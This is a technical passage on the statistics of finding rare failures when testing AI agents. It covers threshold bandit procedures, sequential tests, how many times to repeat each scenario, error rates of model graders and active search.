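Cases with failure rates just below the threshold take the most runs to clear. A case that fails in 4% of runs takes about 2,350 runs, as many as 22 cases that fail in 1%. Raising the threshold from 5% to 10% reduces the number of runs needed to clear the 100 cases from about 10,700 to 3,700, while the number needed to prove the 30% case bad rises only from 8 to 17. However, the all-clear then rules out only failure rates above 10%.

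If no case ever fails, a simple plan comes close to the limit. The tester runs every case 59 times and, if nothing fails, reports that there are no bad cases. A case with a 5% failure rate has less than a 5% chance of passing all 59 runs. The plan takes 5,900 runs, against a limit of about 5,200. The tester doesn't need to divide the permitted error among the 100 cases, because a false all-clear requires a bad case to pass all 59 runs. But the plan stops working when harmless cases occasionally fail, because a case with a 1% failure rate has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 59 runs.

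A false alarm, by contrast, could come from any of the 100 harmless cases, since each could fail unusually often by chance. The stopping rules of Kaufmann and colleagues therefore require stronger evidence to call a case bad than to call the list clean. With their proven thresholds, if the observed rates equal the true ones, the 30% case needs about 70 runs instead of 8, and clearing the 100 cases takes about 72,000 runs instead of 10,700. These thresholds are very cautious, and the tests never gave a wrong answer in the group's main experiments.

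One of their rules can stop earlier by pooling results across cases. Suppose each of ten cases has had five runs, and 15 of the 50 runs failed, with no case failing more than twice. Two failures in five runs is weak evidence that a case is bad when it was picked out from ten. But if all ten failure rates were 5% or lower, the chance of 15 failures would be below one in ten million, so at least one case must be bad, though the tester doesn't yet know which. This is enough to decide whether to release a model, but a developer who has to repair the fault still needs to find the case.

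### The cost of locating the case

The figure of 8 runs applies only if the tester already knows where to look and uses every run on the bad case. It doesn't include the runs needed to find that case.

Suppose one of the 100 cases fails in 30% of runs and the other 99 in 1%. A tester who runs every case once per round first sees the bad case fail after about 280 runs on average. By then, about three runs of harmless cases will also have failed, and the tester will need some extra runs to rule those cases out. Locating the bad case therefore takes about 35 times as many runs as the limit for proving it bad. With ten such bad cases in the list, the tester first sees one fail after about 30 runs.

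Kaufmann and colleagues knew that the limit was incomplete. They proved that a test that treats all cases alike has to run every case at least a little, even when one of them is bad. But their lower bound on these extra runs is very weak. With 100 cases, it is zero unless the permitted error is below one in 2 million, and even then it is a tiny fraction of a run per case.

Li and Cheung (2025), in *Near Optimal Non-asymptotic Sample Complexity of 1-Identification*, studied the full task of naming one arm above a known threshold or answering "None". Their procedure alternates between a cheap search and a strict check:

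1. Search the whole list with a loose error limit, at first one in three, until a candidate emerges or the list looks clean.
2. If there is a candidate, run it again and again, counting only these new runs, until they prove at the full confidence level that it is above the threshold.
3. If the proof takes too long, return to the search with an error limit a third as large.
4. Answer "None" only when the search finds nothing under an error limit stricter than a third of δ.

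With δ at 5%, the procedure cannot return "None" before the fourth search round. The loose limit saves runs because a mistaken candidate wastes only the runs used to check it. A tester can use the same approach without the formulas by treating the first failure as a candidate and checking it with fresh runs.

They proved that this procedure is close to the best possible when there is exactly one arm above the threshold or none. Several arms above it remained an open problem until Li and Cheung (2026), in *Closing the Gap on the Sample Complexity of 1-Identification*, solved it, apart from logarithmic factors. The cost has two parts. To prove that the j-th worst case is bad takes about log(1/δ)/gap² runs, where the gap is the distance from its failure rate to the threshold. To locate a case at least that bad, the tester has to look at about K/j of the K cases, which takes about

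(1/j) × (sum over cases of 1/(larger gap)²)

runs. For each case in the sum, the larger gap is its distance from the threshold or from the j-th worst case, whichever is greater. The permitted error δ appears only in the cost of the proof, so asking for more confidence doesn't make the search itself any longer.

The total depends on which j needs the fewest runs, and the easiest bad case to find may not be the easiest to prove bad. Suppose one of 100 cases fails in 50% of runs, nine fail in 8%, and the rest fail in 1%. With a threshold of 5%, proving one of the 8% cases bad takes at least 330 runs, even if the tester already knows which case it is. The 50% case is harder to locate because there is only one, but a tester who goes through the list in turn sees it fail after about 150 runs on average, and proving it bad takes only a few more. Finding the 50% case and proving it bad therefore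 takes fewer runs here than proving an 8% case bad.

Since the tester can't know the best j in advance, Li and Cheung borrow the idea of brackets. They shuffle the list once and run separate copies of their earlier procedure on the first case, the first two, the first four and so on up to the whole list, with the copies taking turns. The search ends when any copy gives an answer, but only the copy with the full list may answer "None".

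These formulas are more useful for estimating how the required number of runs grows than for deciding how many runs to do. The proof of the lower limit requires a permitted error below one in 100 million, and for 100 cases the logarithmic factors between the upper and lower limits are in the hundreds or more.

### Where to spend the next run

The best split of runs depends on whether there is a bad case, which the tester doesn't yet know. Nearly all the runs should eventually go to the worst case if there is a bad one, but otherwise every case needs a share proportional to 1/*d*, so borderline cases get the most. Kaufmann and colleagues show that two familiar rules each suit only one of these situations.

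William Thompson proposed Thompson sampling in 1933. At each step, the tester draws a possible failure rate for every case from the posterior and runs the case with the highest draw. A case with few runs has a wide range of plausible rates, so its draw is sometimes the highest. As results accumulate, the rule concentrates on the case that fails most, which provides the repeated runs needed to prove that case bad.

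Thompson sampling also concentrates on the worst case when no case is bad. Suppose a case counts as bad if it fails in more than 5% of runs. One case fails in 4% of runs, and 99 others each fail in 1%. The 4% case should get about 18% of the runs, but Thompson sampling eventually gives it nearly all of them. The other 99 get so few that showing there is no bad case takes far too long.

Confidence bounds have the opposite weakness. Under this rule, the tester computes the highest plausible failure rate for each case and runs the case where it is largest. The tester can call the list clean once all these upper bounds lie below the threshold, and always running the case with the highest bound is an efficient way to get there. But when a bad case exists, the tester keeps running the harmless ones too. With one case at 30%, 99 at 1% and a threshold of 5%, a formula that Kaufmann and colleagues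 derived for Gaussian noise gives each harmless case about a fifth as many runs as the bad one, so the 99 together take about 95% of all runs. Demanding more confidence doesn't reduce that share, because the runs on harmless cases grow along with the runs on the bad one.

Kaufmann and colleagues solved the problem with a small change to Thompson sampling. They called the result Murphy sampling, after the law that whatever can go wrong will go wrong. It works as follows:

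1. Draw a possible failure rate for every case from the posterior.
2. If none of the drawn rates is above the threshold, discard the whole set and draw again.
3. Once a set contains at least one rate above the threshold, run the case with the highest rate in that set.

The tester thus always acts as if there were a bad case, however clean the list looks. If there is one, after a while nearly every set passes the second step, and the rule behaves like ordinary Thompson sampling. If there is none, a set passes only when some case happens to draw a high rate. The case with the weakest evidence that it is good is the most likely to do so, and therefore to get the next run. More clean results then make it less likely to draw a high rate again, and another case takes its place. Over time, the evidence for all the cases evens out, which gives each one its correct share of the runs.

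Kaufmann and colleagues proved that the shares converge to the best split in both situations, under mild conditions on the prior. In their simulations, Murphy sampling needed fewer samples than confidence bounds when some of ten arms were on the wrong side of the threshold. On a clean list of five arms, it did about as well as confidence bounds, while ordinary Thompson sampling failed badly.

The rule has some drawbacks. The proof concerns the limit of very high confidence, and Jourdan and Réda (2023), in *An Anytime Algorithm for Good Arm Identification*, point out that it gives no upper bound on the expected number of runs. The original test also reports only whether a bad case exists, so a tester who wants to know which case is bad has to pair the sampling rule with a different stopping rule. Discarding sets takes more computing as evidence grows that the list has no bad case. In their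 2025 experiments, Li and Cheung left Murphy sampling out of the trials without a qualifying arm because it was too slow. The extra computing matters much less to a tester whose runs take minutes and cost dollars.

### An answer at any time

Testers often don't know their final budget, since money may run out early or a worrying result may lead to more funding. Good-arm identification is the problem of finding arms above a known threshold. The original version, in *Good Arm Identification via Bandit Feedback* (2017), uses arms with pass-or-fail results. Its procedure outputs each good arm as soon as there is enough evidence for it, and stops when the evidence indicates that none remain. A tester would get a growing list of bad cases and could stop at the first one.

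Jourdan and Réda designed a version called APGAI that has an answer ready at any moment and needs neither a budget nor a confidence level in advance. After running every case once, the tester gives each case the score

√(number of runs) × (observed failure rate − threshold)

and always runs the case with the highest score. If that score is positive, the case is also the current answer. If no score is positive, the current answer is "none".

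With a threshold of 5%, a case that failed in 6 of 20 runs scores 1.12 and one that failed in 2 of 4 scores 0.90. The tester runs the first case again because the evidence against it is stronger, even though its observed failure rate is lower. When all the scores are negative, the highest score belongs to the case with the weakest evidence of being harmless. A case with 10 clean runs scores −0.16 and one with 40 scores −0.32, so the tester runs the first one next.

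Jourdan and Réda prove that APGAI's chance of a wrong answer falls exponentially with the number of runs, whether or not there is a bad case. Its guarantee can be much better than that of running every case equally often when there is no bad case, particularly if only a few cases are near the threshold, but much worse when there is one. For one case at 30% and 99 at 1%, with a threshold of 5%, the chance of a wrong answer is proven to fall at a rate nearly 40 times slower than for equal sampling. In their experiments, APGAI did better than this suggests and beat equal sampling on most problems. One of the problems used real data on 18 ways of giving stem cells to premature infants with brain damage, and the task was to find a treatment that scored above 0.5.

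The main danger is that APGAI can keep running a case whose failure rate is barely above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 5%, and a case with a 6% failure rate fails on its first run while a case with a 50% rate passes. APGAI keeps running the first case as long as its observed rate stays above 5%, and confirming that its true rate is above 5% takes about 2,700 runs. The 50% case would have needed only a few. Jourdan and Réda saw occasional very long searches when the good arms had unequal means, and found that forcing some runs on neglected arms fixed the problem. Li and Cheung constructed an example with one arm above the threshold and one that always returns exactly the threshold value. If the first draw from the better arm is low, APGAI never tries that arm again and runs forever.

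In experiments, the method that needs the fewest samples depends on how many arms qualify. With 100 Gaussian arms, 5 to 95 of them above the threshold, Jourdan and Réda found that APGAI needed about as many samples as Track-and-Stop, adapted to this problem, and fewer than Murphy sampling. Li and Cheung tested lists of up to 200 arms. When a quarter or more of the arms qualified, their own procedure needed fewer samples than Murphy sampling and Track-and-Stop, but only on the longest lists. When only one arm qualified, the closest match to a rare failure, Murphy sampling and Track-and-Stop needed fewer samples at every list length.

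## How many cases to try and how often to repeat each

A tester whose cases come from a program rather than a fixed list never runs out of new ones. Before every run, the tester has to choose between trying a new case and repeating an old one.

### When every failure is real

Suppose first that good scenarios never fail and the grader never errs, so a single failure proves a scenario bad. As in the earlier example, a generator produces the scenarios, 0.2% of them are bad, and each bad one fails in 30% of runs. The best plan is to run each scenario only once. Finding the first failure then takes an average of 1/(0.002 × 0.3) ≈ 1,670 runs.

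Repeating a scenario does worse than trying a new one because r runs of a bad scenario are at most r times as likely to expose it as one run. Five runs expose a bad scenario 83% of the time, which is less than three times as often as one run. Finding a failure takes about 3,000 runs if every scenario is run five times, and about 5,100 if every scenario is run ten times. A scenario that has passed once has a 0.14% chance of being bad, compared with 0.2% for a new one. The same argument holds for any failure rate, and for a mixture of failure rates.

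The answer changes if new scenarios take a lot of work to build. Suppose building one takes as much work as ten runs, perhaps because someone has to set up a booking system. Finding a failure then takes as much work as about 18,300 runs if each scenario is run once, but only about 9,000 if each is run five times. A sixth run would raise the figure again. The tester should keep repeating a scenario as long as the next run adds more chance of exposing a failure per unit of work than the average so far, with the work of building included in that average. A substitute for the full test that takes less work, if one exists, can also make new scenarios easier to try.

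### How much repeated runs differ

Repeating a case can reveal something new only if the result can change. Many language models have a temperature setting that controls how randomly they pick words. Even at temperature 0, where the model should always pick the most likely word, repeated runs often differ because rounding errors depend on the hardware and on how the server groups requests.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much results vary between repeated runs, using 60,000 runs on 500 programming tasks. They tested three models, each with two agent programs and two temperature settings, and ran each combination ten times on every task. For each combination, the share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of the ten passes. Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the variation. In one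 example at temperature 0, two attempts at the same task were identical for 93 tokens (words or pieces of words), then one continued with "search for" and the other with "check". The first put its new code in the wrong place and failed, while the second succeeded.

Results on single tasks vary much more than the totals do. One of the agents solved 34% of tasks on an average attempt, 53% at least once in five attempts, and 16% all five times. About 37% of tasks therefore had both passes and failures.

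The variation can also be concentrated in a few tasks. *ContractBench* (2026) ran each task three times, using temperature 0, fixed model versions and a simulated clock. Eight tasks accounted for most of the variation, and the other 25 gave nearly the same result every time. In *MemCode* (2026), total scores on a 1,540-question test differed by at most 13 questions across six repeats at temperature 0. Some of that difference came from how an automatic grader judged borderline answers.

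A tester can't always set the temperature to 0. According to *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 rejects the temperature setting when called through Amazon's Bedrock service. Even at temperature 0, other parts of a test can be random. Maji and Chowdhury ran their airline agent at temperature 0, but a second language model played the customer, and the conversations still varied.

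A pass is a reason to move on to a new case, whether or not results vary between runs. If a case always gives the same result, the tester already knows what a repeat would show. If the result varies, an untried case is still more likely to fail than one that has just passed.

### When harmless cases sometimes fail

Now suppose the grader makes random mistakes, so that good scenarios also appear to fail in 1% of runs. As in the earlier example, there are about 17 false alarms for every real failure, so a scenario that fails needs more runs.

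Before any runs, the odds that a scenario is bad are 1 to 499. A bad scenario is 30 times as likely to fail as a good one, so each failure multiplies the odds by 30. Each pass multiplies them by 0.70/0.99, or about 0.71.

| Failures in a row | Odds that the scenario is bad | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 499 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 30 to 499 | 6% |
| 2 | 900 to 499 | 64% |
| 3 | 27,000 to 499 | 98% |

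After one failure, the scenario is still probably harmless, but it is 28 times as likely to be bad as a fresh one, so the tester should run it again. If it passes, the probability that it is bad falls only to about 4%, and the tester should run it once more. A fresh scenario becomes the better choice only after ten passes following the single failure.

### The biased-coin problem

Chandrasekaran and Karp (2012), in *Finding a most biased coin with fewest flips*, studied this search as a problem about coins, where a coin represents a case, a flip is a run and heads is a failure. The supply of coins is unlimited, and a known share α of them are "heavy", meaning they land heads more often than the others. Both probabilities of heads are known. The player wants to find a heavy coin with as few flips as possible, and may stop once some coin is heavy with posterior probability at least 1 − δ.

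The best strategy uses each coin's likelihood ratio, which is the probability of its results if it is heavy divided by their probability if it isn't. A coin that nobody has flipped has a ratio of 1. The player always flips the coin with the highest ratio and stops when one reaches

(1 − α)(1 − δ)/(αδ).

For the scenarios above, with 95% certainty, this threshold is 9,481.

Chandrasekaran and Karp proved that no other strategy needs fewer flips on average, whatever the results so far. They treated each coin as a token that moves forward along a track after heads and back after tails. The game ends when any token reaches the finish. They used an existing theorem about such games to determine which token to move, and showed that it is always the one closest to the finish.

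For a tester, the strategy amounts to giving each case a sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s to decide between two known distributions. The person doing the test updates the likelihood ratio after every result and stops when it crosses an upper or a lower limit. In the example, the search works as follows:

1. Take a fresh scenario and set its ratio to 1.
2. Run it. Multiply the ratio by 30 if it fails or by 0.71 if it passes.
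3. If the ratio is below 1, drop the scenario and return to step 1.
4. If the ratio has reached 9,481, report the scenario as bad. Otherwise, return to step 2.

Most scenarios pass their first run, and the tester drops them immediately. The tester reports a scenario after three failures if it has passed no more than three times. On average the search takes about 1,900 runs, only about an eighth more than when every failure was real. There are many false alarms, but just one harmless scenario in a hundred causes one, and each takes about 11 extra runs to dismiss.

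If the search dropped a scenario as soon as it passed and reported only those that failed three times in a row, it would take more than 18,000 runs, because a bad scenario would have only a 2.7% chance of being reported.

### The least that any search can take

Malloy, Tang and Nowak (2012), in *The Sample Complexity of Search over Multiple Populations*, found a lower limit on the average number of runs. Leaving out some constants, it is

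1/(αD₀) + ln(1/(αδ))/D₁.

D₀ and D₁ are KL divergences. D₀ measures how fast runs on a good case show that it is good, and D₁ measures how fast runs on a bad case show that it is bad. If D₀ is above 1, the first term becomes 1/α, because the tester must run each case at least once. The factor 1/α corresponds to n/m for a finite list.

The first term covers the runs needed to find a bad case, and the second covers the runs needed to confirm it. With all the constants included, the limit for the example is about 1,380 runs, of which fewer than ten are for confirmation. When bad cases are rare, nearly all the runs therefore go to finding one. Asking for 99% certainty instead of 95% usually means waiting for a fourth failure, which hardly changes the total.

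### Why equal repeats are wasteful

Many tests run every case the same number of times. In the example, the best such plan that reaches 95% certainty is to run each scenario seven times and report the first with at least three failures. This takes about 9,500 runs on average, five times as many as the sequential test.

The waste comes from the harmless scenarios, which make up 99.8% of the supply. The tester runs every scenario seven times to confirm the bad ones, but a single pass is usually enough reason to drop a harmless one.

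Malloy and colleagues proved that repeating each case any fixed number of times takes more evaluations in total than the best adaptive search, by a factor that grows as ln(1/α), where α is the fraction of cases that are bad. This logarithm is 6.2 when one case in 500 is bad and 13.8 when one in a million is.

### When the tester doesn't know the rates

The sequential test uses the prevalence and both failure rates, which a tester can often only guess. Guessing too high a prevalence does more harm than guessing too low. Suppose the tester assumes that 1% of scenarios are bad when 0.2% are. The threshold falls from 9,481 to 1,881, and a scenario that just reaches it has a 21% chance of being harmless, instead of 5%. Too low a guess makes the report more reliable and adds few runs unless it is extremely low. Malloy and colleagues therefore recommend guessing low.

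Another method, sequential thresholding, doesn't require the tester to know the failure rate of bad cases. The tester runs a case once, then twice more, then three times more, and drops it after any round whose result looks typical of a good case. Astronomers at the SETI Institute use a similar procedure to look for radio signals from other civilisations. They measure a frequency up to five times and move on at the first weak reading.

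For rare failures, a tester could require at least one failure in each of three rounds before reporting a case. In the example, this takes about 4,900 runs, and 97% of the reports are correct. It takes more runs than the full sequential test because the tester ignores earlier rounds when judging a new one, but about half as many as the best plan with equal repeats.

In *On the Detection of Mixture Distributions*, Jamieson, Haas and Recht (2016) worked out how many more runs are needed when the tester knows less in advance. In the table, Δ is the difference between the failure rates of bad and good cases. The formulas give upper limits on the average number of runs, ignoring constant factors. The last column applies them to the example with δ at 5% and compares each result with the first row.

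| What the tester knows | Repeats per case | Number of runs grows as | Relative size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence and both failure rates | Adaptive | (1/α + ln(1/(αδ)))/Δ² | 1 |
| Prevalence only | Adaptive | ln(ln(1/Δ²)/δ)/(αΔ²) | 4 |
| Both failure rates only | Adaptive | ln(ln(1/α)/δ)/(αΔ²) | 5 |
| Nothing | Adaptive | ln(1/(αΔ²)) × ln(ln(1/(αΔ²))/δ)/(αΔ²) | 44 |
| Prevalence and both failure rates | Fixed | ln(1/(αδ))/(αΔ²) | 9 |

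The constants differ from row to row, so the last column is only a rough guide. A tester who knows either the prevalence or the failure rates avoids most of the penalty. A tester who doesn't know the prevalence can first search as if half the cases were bad, then a quarter, then an eighth, with a stricter error limit each time. A tester who knows neither the prevalence nor the failure rates has to try many combinations of guesses.

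Choosing a fixed number of repeats without knowing the rates can be much worse. With one run per scenario, the supply in the example is indistinguishable from one in which every scenario fails in 1.06% of runs, so the tester could not discover that some scenarios are bad, however many fresh ones they tried. Jamieson and colleagues proved that when the two failure rates are close and the tester uses too few repeats, the required number of cases can grow as 1/α² instead of 1/α.

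### Mistakes that repeating does not fix

So far we have assumed that the grader's mistakes are random, so a good scenario that fails once will probably pass the next time. But a grader may misread a particular scenario every time, perhaps because its instructions describe the correct behaviour badly. In that case, repeating the scenario makes the wrong grade look more certain.

Suppose the grader makes random mistakes and also always fails one good scenario in a thousand. After three failures in a row, the chance that a scenario is really bad is then 5% instead of 98%. Among 10,000 scenarios, 20 are bad and the grader always misjudges ten. A bad scenario fails three times in a row 2.7% of the time, so on average about 0.5 of the 20 will do so, along with all ten misjudged ones. If every run of a scenario fails, the tester should suspect the grader as well as the model.

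Grading the same answer again is even less informative than running the model again. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had model graders judge the same pairs of answers several times. On a deliberately difficult test, the correlation between a grader's errors on repeated attempts ranged from 0.66 to 0.97, where 1 would mean it always repeated its mistakes. A majority vote of five attempts raised the smallest grader's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

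### How often model graders are wrong

In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest uses a model to label posts. If 0.1% of posts break a rule and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags are wrong. They therefore choose prompts that minimize false alarms while still catching enough violations.

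*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a serious false-alarm problem at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for teachers and pupils. The company's model graders flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations over six months, but a second model confirmed only 6% of those flags. The second model could also be wrong, but on a separate set of 2,482 test cases, only 24 of the graders' 4,002 flags were correct. The pass rate for factual accuracy also fell from 97% to 11% in a day when a supplier upgraded one grader's underlying model.

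The company chose a suitable model for each grader, rewrote the instructions to count only clear failures, and had many of the graders judge the same answer up to five times. An answer now counts as a failure only if every judgement is a fail, and grading stops at the first pass, so most answers still take only one call. On the same test cases, the new graders raised 88 flags, of which 43 were correct. They also caught all 570 failures that the team had written to be unmistakable, but this is weak evidence of how well they catch subtler ones. Rohlfs and colleagues also changed several things at once, so repeated judging may account for little of the improvement.

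Graders also miss failures. Random misses only slow the search down. If the grader catches 90% of real failures, a scenario that fails 30% of the time appears to fail 27% of the time, and finding a failure takes about 11% more runs. But if the grader always misses one kind of failure, more runs won't find it.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, found such a gap in the testing of an agent that takes food and drink orders. In 100 test conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, while the automated check flagged none. In a set of 220 conversations, the model grader wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. More runs would not have helped, because the grader had no category for mistakes such as a wrong shopping basket and filed nearly all of these under "brand voice", and the automated check didn't use the grader's scores anyway.

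The balance between misses and false alarms depends on the grader. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests models on human rights, graders based on Grok and Gemini missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers. Fanar, a model developed in Qatar, made 14 to 20 times as many misses as false alarms when its prompt included no examples. ChatGPT made more false alarms than misses.

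A tester who knows a grader's error rates can correct an overall failure rate. If the grader wrongly flags a share *f* of good runs and catches a share *r* of failures, the true rate is

(measured rate − *f*)/(*r* − *f*).

When failures are rare, a small error in *f* ruins the corrected rate. In the example, the true rate over all runs is 0.06%. A grader with *f* at 1% and *r* at 90% would flag about 1.05% of runs, and the formula corrects this to 0.06%. But if the tester uses 1.1% for *f*, the corrected rate is below zero. The correction also doesn't identify which flagged cases are bad. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether agents stay within agreed limits, uses a similar correction only as a secondary check.

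### Using a second grader

A second grader helps to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first grader's. Suppose a scenario has failed three times in a row but has only a 5% chance of being really bad, because the first grader makes persistent errors. If a second grader that catches 90% of real failures and repeats 10% of those errors also fails the scenario, the chance rises to about a third. If the second grader repeats half of the errors instead, its fail verdict raises the chance to only 9%.

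Model graders make many of the same mistakes as each other. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones.

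Other comparisons also found that graders tend to make the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten graders were worth about 3.5 independent ones, even when they were unanimous. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 confident errors by a decision model, a different kind of grader from a language model. Three language models repeated these errors in 218 of their 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected.

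The best second grader may therefore be a person, or a program that checks something definite, such as whether the agent cancelled the right booking. Human review is practical at this stage because few scenarios reach it. In the example, the sequential test would flag about two persistently misjudged scenarios for every bad one, so a person would need to examine about three in all.

The reviewer should also check whether an apparent false alarm is a real failure of another kind. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) planted false claims in source material and tested whether model graders could spot answers that repeated them. Human reviewers looked at 25 flagged answers that did not repeat the planted claim. In 22 of them, the grader had found a different factual error.

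## Choosing the next case from earlier results

The searches so far treated cases as independent. But an airline agent that mishandles one refund will probably mishandle similar ones, so a tester who has seen one such failure should test other refunds next. Active search uses a probability model to account for these links. The theory assumes that this model is correct, which may not be true in practice, and that a single run shows whether a case is bad.

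### The best policy and why nobody can compute it

The best policy is the one that finds the most bad cases on average. Let p(x) be the current probability that case x is bad, and let V(k) be the average number that this policy finds with k runs left. Then V(0) = 0 and

V(k) = max over x of [p(x) + p(x) × V(k − 1 | x is bad) + (1 − p(x)) × V(k − 1 | x is not bad)].

This is a Bellman equation, which reduces a series of decisions to one decision followed by a shorter series. The first term is the chance that the next run finds a bad case. The other two together are the number of bad cases the tester can expect to find in the remaining runs, after updating all the probabilities. With one run left, only p(x) matters, so the tester should choose the case most likely to be bad. With more runs left, a less likely case can be the better choice if its result would reveal a lot about other cases.

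Solving the equation exactly is feasible only for the last few runs. At each step, the tester has to consider n cases with two possible results each, and each of these 2n possibilities leads to about 2n more at the next step. With k runs left, the work grows as (2n)ᵏ. For 10,000 cases, there are 400 million possibilities with two runs left and about 3 × 10²¹ with five.

### Greedy search and short lookahead

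The simplest alternative is the greedy policy, which always runs the case most likely to be bad. Suppose a tester can run five cases. Many of the available cases are each bad with probability 0.4, independently of all the others. Another ten are either all bad, with probability 0.3, or all harmless.

A greedy tester runs five isolated cases and finds 2.0 bad ones on average. Another tester starts with a case from the group, which has a 0.3 chance of being bad. If it is bad, the tester uses the other four runs on the group and finds four more bad cases. If it is harmless, the tester switches to isolated cases and expects to find 1.6 bad ones in the remaining four runs. This second tester finds 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1.6 = 2.62 bad cases on average.

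The group is worth trying first because enough runs are left to make use of a success. With five runs left, the tester should try it if its probability is above about 12%. That threshold rises to 25% with two runs left and 40% on the last run.

Two-step lookahead is a compromise in which the tester solves the Bellman equation as if only two runs remained, does the first, and repeats. In the example, this policy also starts with the group. But if the group's probability were 0.2, two-step lookahead would test only the isolated cases and find 2.0 bad cases on average, while starting with the group would find 2.28.

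Garnett and colleagues proved that for any two lengths of lookahead, there are problems on which the longer one finds more targets by an arbitrarily large factor. A tester who looks only two steps ahead can't tell that a group of a hundred linked cases is worth more than a pair.

### Efficient nonmyopic search

Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Nonmyopic Active Search*, found a way to take the whole remaining budget into account without solving the Bellman equation. The tester pretends that, after the next run, they will have to choose all the remaining cases at once. They would then pick the most likely ones, and the expected number of bad cases among them is simply the sum of their probabilities. With k runs left, the score of case x is

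p(x) + p(x) × S(k − 1 | x is bad) + (1 − p(x)) × S(k − 1 | x is not bad),

where S(k − 1) is the sum of the k − 1 highest probabilities among the other untried cases, after the model has taken the result on x into account. The search works as follows:

1. For each untried case, work out what all the other probabilities would be if it turned out bad, and what they would be if it turned out harmless.
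2. In both situations, add up the k − 1 highest probabilities, and use the two sums to compute the score.
3. Run the case with the highest score and update the model with the real result.
4. Reduce k by one and repeat until no runs are left.

In the example, a case from the group scores 0.3 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1.6 = 2.62 and an isolated case scores 0.4 + 1.6 = 2.0, so the rule starts with the group. It would still do so if the group's probability were 0.2. As the budget runs down, the sums contain fewer terms and learning about other cases adds less to the score, so the search shifts from exploring to collecting failures. For the last two runs, the rule makes the same choices as the best policy.

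Jiang and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts each case from the results on the 50 or 100 cases most similar to it. A simple version adds the number of bad neighbours found to the prior probability, then divides by one more than the number of neighbours tried. With a prior of 0.2%, one bad neighbour raises a case's probability to about 50%, and one harmless neighbour lowers it to 0.1%. Each result changes the probabilities of only a few cases, which makes the scores much faster to compute. Jiang and colleagues also found a bound that rules out most cases without scoring them. In their drug experiments, it excluded about 93% of the pool at each step and cut the computing time per experiment from about a day to about an hour.

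They compared the policies on three kinds of data, with 500 queries in each search:

| Pool | Share of targets | Greedy | Two-step | Efficient nonmyopic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39,788 computer science papers, where the targets came from one conference | 5.5% | 141 | 155 | 189 |
| 118,678 alloys, where the targets can form metallic glass | 4% | 450 | 452 | 466 |
| Over 100,000 compounds, where the targets bind to a given protein (average of 120 searches) | 0.2% to 1.5% | 289 | 297 | 303 |
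| The same compounds with a different chemical description | 0.2% to 1.5% | 255 | 261 | 276 |

Choosing compounds at random would have found between one and seven targets in 500 queries. Most of the benefit therefore comes from a model that links the cases, which the greedy policy also uses. The nonmyopic policy, which looks further ahead, found 34% more targets than the greedy policy in the search for papers, but only 4% to 8% more in the searches for alloys and compounds. In the search for papers, it was behind the greedy policy for the first 80 queries because it was still exploring.

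Each of these searches began with one known target. A tester looking for a first failure has no known failure to start from, so a nearest-neighbour model gives every case the same probability unless the tester supplies different priors.

Computing time matters more when the pool is very large or decisions have to be quick. Nguyen, Sarkar and Garnett (2024), in *Amortized nonmyopic active search via deep imitation learning*, trained a small neural network on artificial problems to imitate the nonmyopic policy, then used it on pools of up to 6.7 million items with only a minor loss in performance. A tester whose runs take an hour each usually has time to compute the original policy.

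### When one failure is enough

The count of bad cases is the wrong score for a tester who needs only one. In the example with five runs, starting with the group finds more bad cases on average but is slightly less likely to find any:

| Policy | Bad cases found on average | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated cases only (greedy) | 2.0 | 92.2% |
| Group first | 2.62 | 90.9% |

The group's only advantage is the four extra bad cases that follow a success, and a tester who has already stopped gains nothing from them.

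The single-failure problem is also simpler, because testing stops at the first failure and every result before it is a pass. Any policy is therefore a fixed order of cases, which the tester could write down before the first run. The model still matters in choosing that order, because each pass changes the probability that each remaining case will fail.

Finding the best order is a known problem called min-sum set cover. In *Approximating Min-sum Set Cover*, Feige, Lovász and Tetali (2002) look for the order of a collection of sets, which together cover some elements, that minimizes the average time until each element is first covered. For the tester, an element is one possibility for which cases are bad, and each case covers the possibilities in which it is bad. A possibility twice as likely as another counts as two elements. The average covering time is then the expected number of runs until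 the first failure. Possibilities with no bad cases don't affect which order is best, because the tester has to run the whole list in any order.

The greedy algorithm for min-sum set cover always picks the set that covers the most elements still uncovered. In a search, this matches the greedy policy, which picks the case most likely to be bad given that all the earlier ones passed. Feige and colleagues proved that the greedy order takes at most four times as long on average as the best order. The tester can follow the greedy order using only the model's posterior probabilities, without listing all the possibilities.

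Greedy selection is not always best, even when the tester needs only one failure. Suppose a model has exactly one of ten equally likely faults. Request A fails under faults 1 to 6, request B under faults 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8, and request C under faults 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10. Greedy selection starts with A, which has a 60% chance of failing. If A passes, the tester still needs to run B and possibly C, so the search takes 1.6 runs on average. Running B first, then C if B passes, takes 1.5 runs on average, because B fails half the time and C fails whenever B passes.

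The proof of the factor of four bounds how quickly any other order could cover the probability that greedy has not yet covered. Suppose the next greedy choice covers a tenth of that remainder. Greedy picks the case that covers the most, so no other case could cover more than a tenth. Any order therefore needs at least five runs to cover half of the remainder, and it takes longer to cover the other half. This comparison loses a factor of two in time and another in probability, which together make four.

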